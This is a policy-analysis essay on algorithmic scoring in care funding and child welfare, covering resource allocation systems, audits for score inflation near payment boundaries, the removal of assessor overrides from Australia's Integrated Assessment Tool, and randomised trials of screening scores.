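In *Putting the cart before the horse*, Series and Clements (2013) used freedom of information requests to study resource allocation systems at 20 councils. Supporters had promised that these systems would be simpler, fairer and more transparent than a social worker's judgement, but the findings challenged all three claims. Some councils refused to explain their systems, and others sent formulas so complex that the underlying assumptions were unclear. A few councils calculated family help in ways that could penalise people who lived with a carer. Series (2013) adds in her summary of the findings that some groups received budgets much lower than the system had indicated, even where the council claimed to treat everyone alike. Overall, the systems did not accurately predict what people got.

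More recent figures support this. Burke and Hancock, in *Indicative and Agreed Personal Budgets for Older People*, analysed one council's records for January 2019, when a point was worth £147.11 a year. For 2,257 people aged 65 or over, indicative budgets totalled £46.3 million and agreed budgets £37.6 million, an average difference of £3,849 per person. The two budgets were within 25 per cent of each other for about 45 per cent of people. Among those who mainly received home care, almost a third had an indicative budget at least 1.75 times the agreed one. Most of the council's clients had no indicative budget on record, so the results may not be typical even of that council.

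Here the first estimate was too high, whereas Garlick's contingency would make it too low. In both cases, much of the money depends on what happens between the estimate and the final agreement. The English systems are therefore less like CANS than they first appear. Points affect payment less, so there is less incentive to inflate them, but budget concerns can also affect the amount during the later negotiation.

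*The FACE RAS* (2015), a guide by FACE Recording & Measurement Systems, whose software Hackney used, says that costs can be predicted accurately from the needs and support costs of thousands of people. Burke and Hancock describe conflicting evidence. One study found that the FACE method came much closer to agreed budgets than a simple price per point, while another found that two councils using it did no better than ten others. Even a perfect match would show only that the software predicts what councils spend, which may differ from what people need.

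### The case for an early figure, and practice now

Supporters of indicative budgets have a good reply to much of this criticism. Duffy and Waters, who helped to develop the idea at the charity In Control, pointed out that councils rationed care whether or not they used a formula. Someone who knows roughly how much money is available can plan her own week, and perhaps hire a neighbour she trusts instead of accepting whatever the council has already bought. Think Local Act Personal's *Assessment*, guidance from a partnership of social care organisations, says knowing the figure lets people plan on an equal footing with professionals. It attributes many of the problems to councils wanting every estimate to be both accurate and affordable.

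A rough figure can serve that purpose as long as the council will raise it if it is too low. If staff treat it as a ceiling, the person can only plan how to manage with too little. Duffy himself came to see this danger, and in *A Fair Budget* he and Etherington warn that councils may be using overcomplicated systems to make illegal and unjustified cuts.

The Care Act does not require a resource allocation system. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Brighton & Hove City Council (18 018 290)* restates the Act's guidance that councils must allocate money in a timely, transparent and sufficient way, and that the final budget must be what it costs the council to meet the person's needs. The courts have accepted resource allocation systems as a starting point. Wokingham Borough Council says it uses none and decides case by case, and Think Local Act Personal notes that other councils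 have been moving towards professional judgement. Without a formula, councils still set a budget, but an auditor has no table to inspect.

Devon County Council's *Estimated budget* (2019), a web page last updated in October 2026, is a good example of openness. It publishes the council's rules, its rates, including £24.48 for an hour of home care, and its promise not to reduce any final estimate "due to affordability". But six months into the 2026/27 financial year, most of the rates shown were still for 2025/26. If the council was also using them in its calculations while providers charged more, its estimates would buy less care even though nobody had reduced them.

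### Looking for scores just above a payment boundary

If people adjust scores to reach the next payment, too many scores will fall just above the boundary and too few just below it. In the table, which uses invented figures, 50 points earn more than 49. An auditor counts how many people have each total, then uses the totals further from the boundary to estimate how many people would have the totals near it if the numbers changed smoothly.

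| Total points | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected people | 58 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 51 |
| Actual people | 59 | 56 | 40 | 27 | 85 | 66 | 51 | 52 |

There are 44 fewer people than expected at 48 and 49 points, and 44 more than expected at 50 and 51. Most likely, somebody moved about 44 people over the 50-point line. If the higher block pays £1,500 more a year, this costs £66,000 a year. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would put roughly half of the 112 people with 49 or 50 points on each side of the line and would almost never produce a split of 27 to 85.

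The questionnaire itself can produce uneven totals. Lincolnshire County Council's *Resource Allocation System*, a 2021 disclosure, awards 0, 5, 10, 44 or 76 points for night-time care, so some totals come up more often than others. The auditor should therefore look at a year when the boundary was different. If the council moves it from 50 to 55 and the cluster of scores moves too, the questionnaire can't be the cause. A cluster just below a boundary would suggest that staff are holding scores down, perhaps because higher sums need a senior manager's approval.

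This test finds nothing if a council pays the same amount for every point, as Lincolnshire does, because there is no boundary to cross. There, the test can compare neighbouring answers instead. Needing help at night several times a month earns 10 points, and needing it several times a week earns 44. At £55.62 a point, the difference adds £1,891 to the indicative budget. If the council changes the points for an answer and the share of people choosing it changes soon afterwards, money is probably influencing the answers.

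### Comparing scores with case notes

A cluster of scores just above a boundary shows that people moved them, but they may have had good reason. A caseworker who hesitates between two answers may reasonably choose the one that pays for enough help. To check whether the moves were justified, the auditor can take 100 files with 50 or 51 points and 100 from the middle of a block, hide the scores and payments, and ask experienced assessors to score each person from the notes.

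The second group provides the baseline. Suppose the assessors give a lower total than the original in 41 of the files near the boundary and in 14 of the others. The difference of 27 in 100 is close to the 29% implied by the table, where 44 of the 151 people with 50 or 51 points were surplus. By both methods, more than a quarter of the scores just above the line would then be too high.

The person who raised the score often wrote the case notes too, so records that nobody writes to set a payment, such as a teacher's reports or a home care worker's visit log, are better evidence. Staff in Wisconsin were supposed to interview teachers for CANS but usually had time to speak only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers. An auditor there could also list the scores that rose within a few weeks of foster parents threatening to give notice, and check whether the notes mention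 any change in the child.

### Checking whether the table follows the budget

The last check is how the council itself adjusts the value of a point, which requires several years of points-to-money tables, care prices and adult social care budgets. Suppose a council values a point at £100 and pays £22 for an hour of home care. The next year, its budget falls, the hourly price rises to £23.10 and the council lowers the point to £95. Somebody with 100 points could previously buy about 455 hours a year and can now buy 411, almost 10 per cent fewer, although their recorded needs haven't changed. Keeping the point at £100 would still have cut their hours by nearly 5 per cent.

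A council can reduce people's budgets without changing the price of a point by awarding fewer points for the same answers. An auditor can check for this by inventing ten people, keeping their circumstances fixed and running them through each year's questionnaire and table. Burke and Hancock cite a study that made a similar comparison between councils. One invented person's indicative budget ranged from £41 to £410 across 33 councils' systems, and another's from £16 to £331.

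A council can at least spend less honestly by lowering the value of a point and announcing the change, because the record of need stays accurate. Garlick quotes guidance from the Association of Directors of Adult Social Services under which any change that gives new applicants smaller budgets is a policy decision that needs a clear rationale, an equality assessment and public scrutiny. A council that has made such a change should be able to produce documents showing that it met these requirements.

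If the table hasn't changed, the auditor should look at the gap between indicative and agreed budgets. Councils don't routinely publish both figures, but *Personal budgets*, a critique of the policy, notes that people can get them through freedom of information requests, and that campaigners asked all 33 London councils for a year's figures. Suppose agreed budgets average 95 per cent of indicative ones in one year and 82 per cent in the next, when the council has less to spend. Unless the people applying have changed, the council made the cut during negotiations, where each person sees only their own figure.

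## Checking who may overrule the score

An English council can cut a person's budget in negotiation only because its staff are free to depart from the formula. Other agencies restrict or remove that freedom. An override is a worker's decision to depart from what a score recommends or requires. The rules on overrides affect both how much an agency spends and how many people it misses, but they are usually in a staff manual, where few people would look for a budget decision.

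### What a one-way rule does

Suppose a funder uses a tool to classify 1,000 older people, and each level of support costs A$10,000 a year more than the one below. If assessors could change any result, they would move 120 people up one level and 50 down one. They would be right about 90 of the 120 and 40 of the 50, and the tool would be right about the other 40 people. The table shows what would happen under four rules. Costs are relative to following the tool every time, and the last two columns count only the 170 people on whom the assessors and the tool disagree.

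| Rule | Change in yearly cost | People with too little support | People with too much support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may raise or lower | +A$700,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Staff may only raise | +A$1,200,000 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff may only lower | −A$500,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Staff may change nothing | None | 90 | 40 |

A funder worried about missed cases would let staff raise people's scores, while one worried about money would let staff lower them. Few agencies would publish a rule that only lets staff lower scores, but requiring a manager's signature only for increases comes close to one.

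With these assessors, a complete ban favours saving money over protecting people, even though it stops reductions as well as increases. Compared with leaving the assessors free to overrule the score, it saves A$700,000 a year and leaves 80 more people with too little support. If the assessors had usually moved people down, the same ban would have cost money. The case for a ban also depends on how often the assessors are right. If they were right about only 30 of the 120 increases, leaving them free would put 90 people on a level they didn't need, while the ban would leave only 30 people with too little support.

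An agency can also push staff towards one decision without banning the other. To override the AFST's default of investigating high-risk reports, staff need a supervisor's approval and must justify the decision in writing. Following the default takes less effort, so the rule favours protection and uses up investigators' time. Even small differences in effort can affect what staff do. In Wisconsin, caseworkers inflated children's scores partly because requesting an exceptional payment took longer.

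### How Australian assessors lost the override

Australia went furthest by banning changes to the needs score from its Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor goes through the tool's questions with an older person, which can take up to three hours in complex cases. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification, and another sets the person's priority. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. The classifications apply to Support at Home, the programme that replaced Home Care Packages on 1 November 2025.

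Early versions of the tool let assessors use their own judgement. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report of a 2026 Senate hearing, says prototyping began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. The assessors could override the result, and they told the department they valued the free-text boxes where they could write about the person.

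A larger trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The consultancy Taylor Fry's review of the data appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a release of internal papers. The department had not yet decided how far humans would continue to make the final decisions on funding, and further testing was meant to inform that choice. Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024/25 without determining them, and called such a period prudent. It did not review the model, and it treated whether the system could replace a human decision-maker as outside its scope.

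The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them. This left answers from at most about 660 people for estimating how each problem affects the need for care.

It is less clear when the government decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic dates the decision to the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, delivered in May 2024. But Greg Pugh, the official it quotes, seems to have been answering a question about the decision to use an algorithm when he said that decision went through the normal budget process. When asked who removed the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government".

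Assessors were told about the change much later. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, the department's workforce guide of May 2025 still said that they could accept or adjust the tool's results. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* places the ban between that month and 1 November. The department's papers include a notice of the new manual, planned for 31 October, and talking points for phone calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. One question that officials prepared for begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The wording shows that officials expected this objection, but it isn't an admission, because officials often imitate their critics when they draft such questions.

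Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a betrayal of what the group had meant to build, according to HelloCare (2026). Aged Care Guide adds that officials had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, and that the algorithm had no trial before launch. The department regularly cites its 22,000 trial assessments. These statements can both be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied the data for building the algorithm, but did not test the finished algorithm on new people when nobody could correct it.

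### What is left for the assessor to decide

Under the new manual, assessors may override the tool only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They may not move somebody from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department bases this ban on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets criteria for each level and, as the department interprets it, allows no departure from them. The ban covers First Nations people too, although the department says assessors should consider culturally appropriate questionnaires. If an assessor overrides a result, the software prompts them for a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise any misuse with the assessor's employer, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

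Under these exceptions, an assessor who believes that someone's home care level is too low cannot raise it but can recommend residential care, if that is also suitable. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among several features of the programme that "all too often" hasten people's decline and their entry into residential care or hospital. It also lists long waits and higher charges, so it can't show how much the IAT contributes.

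At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, for the department, answered that the delegate checks that staff have filled in the tool properly and that the record describes the person accurately. The delegate can therefore correct a wrong answer but can't object to the score the algorithm calculates from correct answers.

The assessment still has free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an assessor ticks the boxes showing that a man can wash and dress himself. She also writes that he has twice left the gas on since his wife died and hides it from his daughter. If no tick-box covers this, he will get the same funding level as a man with the same ticks and no such history. The department says the notes help the assessor write a support plan. That is useful, but the plan has to fit within a funding level that the notes could not affect.

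Assessors who cannot overrule a result can still influence it by changing the answers they enter. In HelloCare (2026), a person who is both an assessor and a delegate describes getting clients a better result by recording what the clients can do alone and ignoring help from relatives. The same person says that some colleagues' entries are not clinically accurate. This is one account from a Facebook group, so it can't show how common the practice is, but it matches what caseworkers in Wisconsin did. Adjusting answers this way would damage the records more than an open override, which keeps the original answers and adds a reason.

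### The case for taking discretion away

Pugh told the hearing that the old system, Home Care Packages, wasn't working. People with similar clinical needs could get very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, about 20 to 25 per cent of packages were approved at level four, the most expensive, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. He said some people received more than they needed, and pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the scheme.

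The regional gap is the stronger part of this case. Populations differ, and a remote area may assess people only once they are very frail, but a population would have to be unusual to need the top level nearly three times as often. If the gap came from assessors' habits, it was unfair to people in the stricter regions, whose taxes were paying for more generous decisions elsewhere. An override that anyone could use without giving a reason would probably bring back some of the gap.

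The unspent money is weaker evidence of overfunding. People may have more money than they need, but they may also have no care worker available in their town, be saving for a bad month, or be unable to afford the charges that come with using a service. To support the claim, the department would need to show that people with unspent funds had no unmet needs.

An algorithm guarantees the same classification for the same answers, but different assessors may record different answers for the same person. About 24 per cent of IAT assessments take place over the phone, where the assessor cannot watch someone get up from a chair. Pugh himself said the tool is only as strong as the information people enter. Removing the override does nothing to reduce the differences between assessors, and it takes away one way of correcting them. The department could measure those differences by having two assessors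 see the same few hundred people separately.

### What the review figures can show

A dissatisfied person, or their registered supporter, has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. At the time of the hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests under the new Act since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24.

Neither the 13 per cent figure nor the 24 changes as a share of all assessments in the country, which is close to zero, is a valid error rate. More than three-quarters of the requests were still waiting. People ask for a review because they believe something went wrong, and they may also be the ones with a relative who can write the letter. Somebody with dementia who lives alone is unlikely to appear in the figures. The 800 requests also cover decisions by assessment organisations in general, so some may have nothing to do with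 the funding level.

Later figures from Aged Care Guide show that reviews changed decisions more often. Of 541 requests, applicants had withdrawn 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, which is 24 per cent of all requests but 59 per cent of the 224 decided on their merits. If the earlier 181 also included withdrawn and invalid requests, the 13 per cent figure greatly understated an applicant's chances once a reviewer looked at the case.

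Even 59 per cent isn't an error rate for the algorithm, because many changes may correct an answer that an assessor entered wrongly. And if reviewers must apply the same Rules as delegates, they can't raise somebody's level merely because the result makes no clinical sense, so such errors would be counted among the 92 affirmed decisions. The department could make the figures far more useful by publishing the reason for each change, whether it raised or lowered the level, and how many reviewers wrote that they disagreed with an outcome they couldn't change.

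SBS points out that nobody has published a direct measure of the tool's accuracy. Swerissen, whom it interviewed, conservatively guessed that the error rate was "within one per cent", and said that a one-level mistake near the top of the scale would leave a person with four fewer hours of care a week. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024-25. At that volume, a one per cent error rate would affect 2,000 people a year.

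### What is known about the budget motive

The documents show that money was part of the system's purpose. The department planned to use the trial data both to classify people and for budget costings, including the government's mid-year update. Pugh said the decision to use an algorithm was made in the budget process and listed overfunding among the old scheme's faults. The department also limits how many people get help. The Parliament of Australia's *Concluding comments*, a chapter of an earlier Senate report, called for the release of 83,000 promised home care packages by mid-2026. It cited more than 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment, and said that "rationing care through packages" breached the rights-based system the new Act promised.

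None of this establishes that anyone removed the override to save money. Nearly every large spending programme goes through the budget process, so going through it shows little on its own. The department's stated reasons are consistency, equity and the wording of the Rules. That wording explains why a delegate must comply, but not why the government made Rules that leave no room for judgement. The papers that might settle the matter are hard to get. The department released its emails about the override from October 2025 with most of the internal deliberation and legal advice blacked out.

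Critics' claims go further than the documents. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, says in Aged Care Insite that the tool is "consistently under-assessing older Australians". Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's own aged care advisory panel, has compared it to Robodebt, in which an earlier government used automated calculations to demand unlawful debts from welfare recipients. He objects that clinicians can't depart from the algorithm even when they disagree with it. But Robodebt was also a savings measure, and the comparison can lead listeners to assume the same of the IAT. Ruston's claim could well be true, and it is consistent with the review figures, but proving it would require independently reassessing a random sample of people.

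The department probably holds better evidence than either side has used. For at least some of the time before November 2025, assessors could accept or adjust the IAT's results. If the software logged their choices, a clerk could count how many people assessors moved up and how many they moved down, then calculate the difference in cost, as in the invented example at the start of this section. If increases far outnumbered reductions, officials could have known that a ban on overrides would save money. The documents to request are that count and any costing of Support at Home with and without an override.

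Spending less on home care may not save money overall. In the invented example, the ban keeps 90 people on a level A$10,000 too low, which saves A$900,000 a year on them. If residential care costs the government A$80,000 a year more than care at home, 12 extra people in residential care for a year would cost the government more than that saving. The Inspector-General warned of this effect, saying the programme's settings risk putting "unsustainable pressure" on the aged care budget they are supposed to contain.

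### The inquiries of 2026

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reports that in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the IAT. In the report, published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results.

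The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. Under the first, people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms. Under the second, an oversight body should monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness, the IAT was a "technological black box".

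A year earlier, an official had rejected that description in one of the released emails, writing on 19 October 2025 that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". In the same email, the official said that the Rules set out only two of the algorithm's three layers, which cover what a person can do and how well existing help meets their needs. The Rules leave out the regression equations for the third layer, which covers the "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than another. The official was right that an expert could check such equations, but the expert would need access to them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

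The investigation is strong evidence that the process was unfair to people who got a wrong result, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Ruston's bill to restore the override had already passed the Senate but met opposition in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority.

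The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 and was due to report on 24 November 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program*. On 26 November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that the committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes an interim report calling for immediate changes to the law, and rightly notes that an override would not fix whatever causes the wrong results, so errors that assessors didn't notice would remain.

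The government's answer is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which EconoTimes says should open in January 2027. An independent review of the classification and priority algorithms should report in the first half of that year. Whether the new route helps will depend on how officials define "exceptional". Someone the tool misjudges because of a rare combination of illnesses would fit the term well. But if the tool regularly underrates the needs of people who can walk and dress but can't be left alone, they might not qualify, because their circumstances are common. The route would also add little to the existing reviews if it could only correct wrongly entered answers.

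### What workers do when they are free to disagree

The dispute over restoring the override is partly about whether workers would use it well. The most relevant evidence comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, where screeners are allowed to disagree with the AFST.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a software fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a displayed score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the screeners which scores were wrong, so they must have been drawing on the allegation and the family's records. Under the Australian rules, a delegate who spotted a faulty input of this kind could fix it, but could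 do nothing about a fault in the score's calculation.

In that study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the model should have produced. The screeners showed that they could notice these software errors. The fault gave no way to test whether they could notice when a correctly calculated score misrepresents a child's risk, which is a different and possibly harder task.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children was 9 per cent with screeners deciding, and would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm. In interviews, screeners said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for things the tool couldn't take into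 account. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and the smaller gap is an improvement only if the algorithm's gap was larger than the difference in danger between the two groups of children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations shrank after the county introduced the AFST, which suggests that screeners produced a smaller gap with the score than without it. Cheng and colleagues compared the same practice with a different alternative, and their results suggest that screeners using the score produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have. The two findings are compatible, and both favour letting a worker see a score and disagree with it.

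Neither study can be applied to the IAT without caution. AFST screeners do not set anybody's income or care package, and the families they assess rarely want a higher score. An Australian assessor, by contrast, meets a person at home who wants a higher score. Out of sympathy, she may raise a level that the tool set correctly, as the government fears.

### Counting overrides

An agency that allows overrides can check their effect with records it should already keep: the tool's result, the result the worker asked for, the final decision, the reason, who approved it and the difference in cost. The auditor should count refused requests as well as successful ones, because a budget limit is most likely to show up in the refusals. The figures in the table are invented, and each level is again worth A$10,000 a year.

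| Request | Number | Approved | Yearly cost of approved changes | Yearly cost avoided or kept by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one level | 200 | 90 (45%) | +A$900,000 | A$1,100,000 avoided |
| Lower one level | 60 | 57 (95%) | −A$570,000 | A$30,000 kept |

Supervisors here approve nearly every reduction and fewer than half of the increases. They may be protecting the budget, or assessors may be asking for too many increases. To find out, the auditor can have experienced assessors score the files blind, as with the files near a payment boundary. If they would have given increases to 66 of the 110 people whom supervisors refused, the agency is saving A$660,000 a year by refusing people who qualified. If they would have given increases to only ten, the supervisors were right to refuse most of the requests.

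Another check is to compare approval rates across the financial year. If supervisors approve 60 per cent of increases in the first quarter but only 30 per cent in the last, while the files look much the same, they are probably responding to how much money is left.

Later outcomes are harder to interpret. People whose increases a supervisor approved may go into hospital more often than those refused, because supervisors approve the most serious cases. Comparing different supervisors' clients is fairer if a rota decides which supervisor gets each request. Suppose one supervisor approves 70 of 100 increases and another approves 30 of 100, and that within a year 16 of the first supervisor's clients and 24 of the second's enter residential care. The 40 extra approvals coincided with eight fewer admissions, or one for every five. If each increase costs A$10,000 a year, that is A$50,000 a year in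 home care for each admission avoided. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real audit would need many more requests and several supervisors.

If assessors are banned from overriding the tool, there are no overrides to count. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. The agency can instead ask assessors to record the level they would choose before they run the tool. This changes nothing for the person, but it shows which way the assessor would have overridden the result. Some assessors may exaggerate to make a point, so a second assessor should see a random sample of the same people. The auditor should also compare each version of the answers, if the software keeps them. Answers that change after a disappointing first result, with nothing new in the notes, suggest that staff are overriding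 the tool by adjusting its inputs.

If Australia restores the override, the government could use the same log to address its worry about differences between regions. An office that raises 40 per cent of its results, when similar offices raise 8 per cent, would have to explain why, and reviewers could read its files to see whether it was being generous or the tool was failing local people.

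## Testing whether people are safer for the same money

An override log shows how often staff depart from a score, but not whether anyone is safer as a result. To find that out, a researcher has to hold one side of the trade-off fixed, either by checking whether fewer people come to harm with the same number of interventions or by checking whether the agency spends less for the same level of harm. In both cases, the measure of harm should come from records the agency doesn't produce, such as hospital records, because the agency's own records change whenever its decisions do.

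### Holding one goal still

The invented county receives 1,000 reports a week, 100 of them about children in serious danger. Without a score, its screeners pick 400 families to visit and reach 55 of those children. With a score, they reach 70 in 400 visits, or 55 in 300. The county could use the score to reach 15 more children or to make 100 fewer visits, and either would be a real gain. But it could also cut visits to 300 by ignoring the score and sending out fewer investigators, and it would then reach only about 41 children. The county could truthfully write "investigations down 25 per cent" in its annual report whether those 300 visits reached 55 children or 41.

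A fall in investigations therefore does not show that children are better protected. It is also poor evidence of a saving, because a missed child may later become a more expensive case, or cost the local hospital money instead of the county. The number of children removed from their homes is no better a measure, since it depends on how many foster homes are available and can rise because investigators have started visiting the right families.

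### The Colorado trial

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers met to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the software showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child's predicted risk of removal from home within two years, based on the family's history but not the new allegation. For the other families, it showed no score. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Teams were free to ignore the score and managers did not monitor its use, but the notes record it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

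The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The main hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the first year, which left time for injuries to appear. The researchers chose this restriction after registering their plan, but they say the results hold for the full sample.

Children in the group without scores had 21 hospital visits for injury per 100 children, counting from 30 days after the referral. The group with scores had about 15, or 29 per cent fewer. The paper describes this difference as 6 percentage points, but it is 6 visits per 100 children, and one child can make several visits. The published standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 fewer visits per 100 children, so the true reduction could be as small as 6 per cent or as large as 51 per cent. The share of referrals investigated stayed at about 30 per cent, although nobody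 had imposed a quota.

Staff seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to visit among those with similar scores. The investigation rate for high-scoring children hardly changed, so extra visits to them don't explain the result. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 per cent when it hadn't. Children whose cases the teams closed also came to less harm afterwards, though the evidence for this is weaker.

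The meeting notes suggest a reason. Teams with a score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and for higher-scoring children they talked more about what was new and what was past. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a long and disorganised history, so the team could give more attention to the current allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted people to look harder at the family's past.

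The researchers also asked whether the county should have required an investigation above some score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose cases staff closed came to far more harm than average, so a rule might have helped them. When teams could see the score, most of that excess harm disappeared. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth, and the researchers judge that the further gain would have been modest.

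That conclusion is less certain than the injury result, because no group in the trial worked under such a rule and few children received each score. It also seems to conflict with evidence from Allegheny, where Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found fewer injuries among children just above the score that triggers investigation by default. Both findings could be true, because Colorado's teams had to discuss each case until they all agreed, which may have left fewer mistakes for a rule to correct.

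### Why the two goals need not conflict

The trial is the best evidence that an agency can protect children better without more investigations. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a different caseload or another new policy produced the result, and the hospitals had no part in the screening decisions. The researchers also checked visits for cancer and COVID, which a better screening decision should not affect, and found no difference. The total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly either, which makes it less likely that families were avoiding doctors for fear of another report.

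The gain came from choosing better which cases to investigate, while the number of investigations stayed the same. An agency can keep improving this way only until its staff choose as well as the information allows. The trial doesn't show whether 30 per cent was the right share to investigate, or how many children a county could safely leave unvisited if it cut that share to 25 per cent.

Injuries are also an incomplete measure of maltreatment. Hospital visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were rare, at 1.3 per 100 children, and hardly changed. Visits for assault and self-harm fell by about a third, but that could be chance. The clearest result apart from injuries came from an index of harm that combined five kinds of hospital visit. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample was 1.6 per cent without the score and about 0.5 per cent with it. Hospital records miss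 most neglect, and nobody measured how investigations affected families who did not need one.

The findings on race are striking but rest on few children. When children had below-average scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared. The sample included only 170 Black children, in a county where 92 per cent of residents are white, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

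The tool cost about $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain. Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 per cent. They treat each as a prevented case of maltreatment with a lifetime cost of $250,000, a quarter of which falls on the government. That gives public savings of $1.25 million, against costs of about $280,000 over two years. The assumption is generous, but preventing five real cases would cover the tool's cost. However, the savings would go mainly to special education, criminal justice and public health insurance. The child protection agency made the same number of investigations, and its team meetings were not measurably shorter, so the trial showed no staff saving that a director could put in next year's budget.

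Neither researcher built the tool, but its developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, supplied the scores, the group assignments and the cost figures. The trial was also part of a research programme led by the AFST's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. It was registered in advance and used outside hospital records, which limits how much these ties could have shaped the result. A repeat in another county by a team with no connection to the developer would still be very valuable.

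### What studies of agency records add

Other studies cover far more children but measure outcomes that agencies partly decide themselves. Allegheny County paid for an evaluation of the AFST by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University. They compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the AFST with about 34,000 referred in the 18 months after its full introduction. They compared simple averages, looked for breaks in the monthly trend, and adjusted for changes in the kinds of family reported.

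| Outcome in Allegheny | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children whose case led to further action, or whom someone reported again within 60 days | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Screened-out children whom nobody reported again within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Referred children whom staff screened in | 48.2% | 46.2% |

The improvement in the first row, adjusted for the mix of cases, comes to about 24 more children a month whom staff were right to investigate, almost all of them white. The rate for Black children barely changed, from 47.3 to 47.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points at the launch, then declined about 0.3 points a month faster than before. The faster decline could be chance, but if it was real and continued, it would have erased the gain in about three years.

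The second row may show a small loss, with staff wrongly screening out about 11 more children a month, but this too could be chance. The third row shows a fall in the share of referred children who were investigated, but that share was already falling before the tool arrived, and the fall largely stopped afterwards. The number of children referred rose from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month. On those rounded figures, the county went from investigating about 770 children a month to about 880, although its own summary reported no substantial rise. If more people call the hotline, spending can rise even when the share of children investigated stays the same.

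The table doesn't measure harm directly. "Further action" is the county's decision, and a repeat report depends on somebody calling. In the tool's favour, Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the investigating caseworkers didn't see the score, so they can't have opened a case because it was high. But a busier or more cautious office could still have changed the figures without any child being safer. The home-visit rule that changed at the same time could also have affected them.

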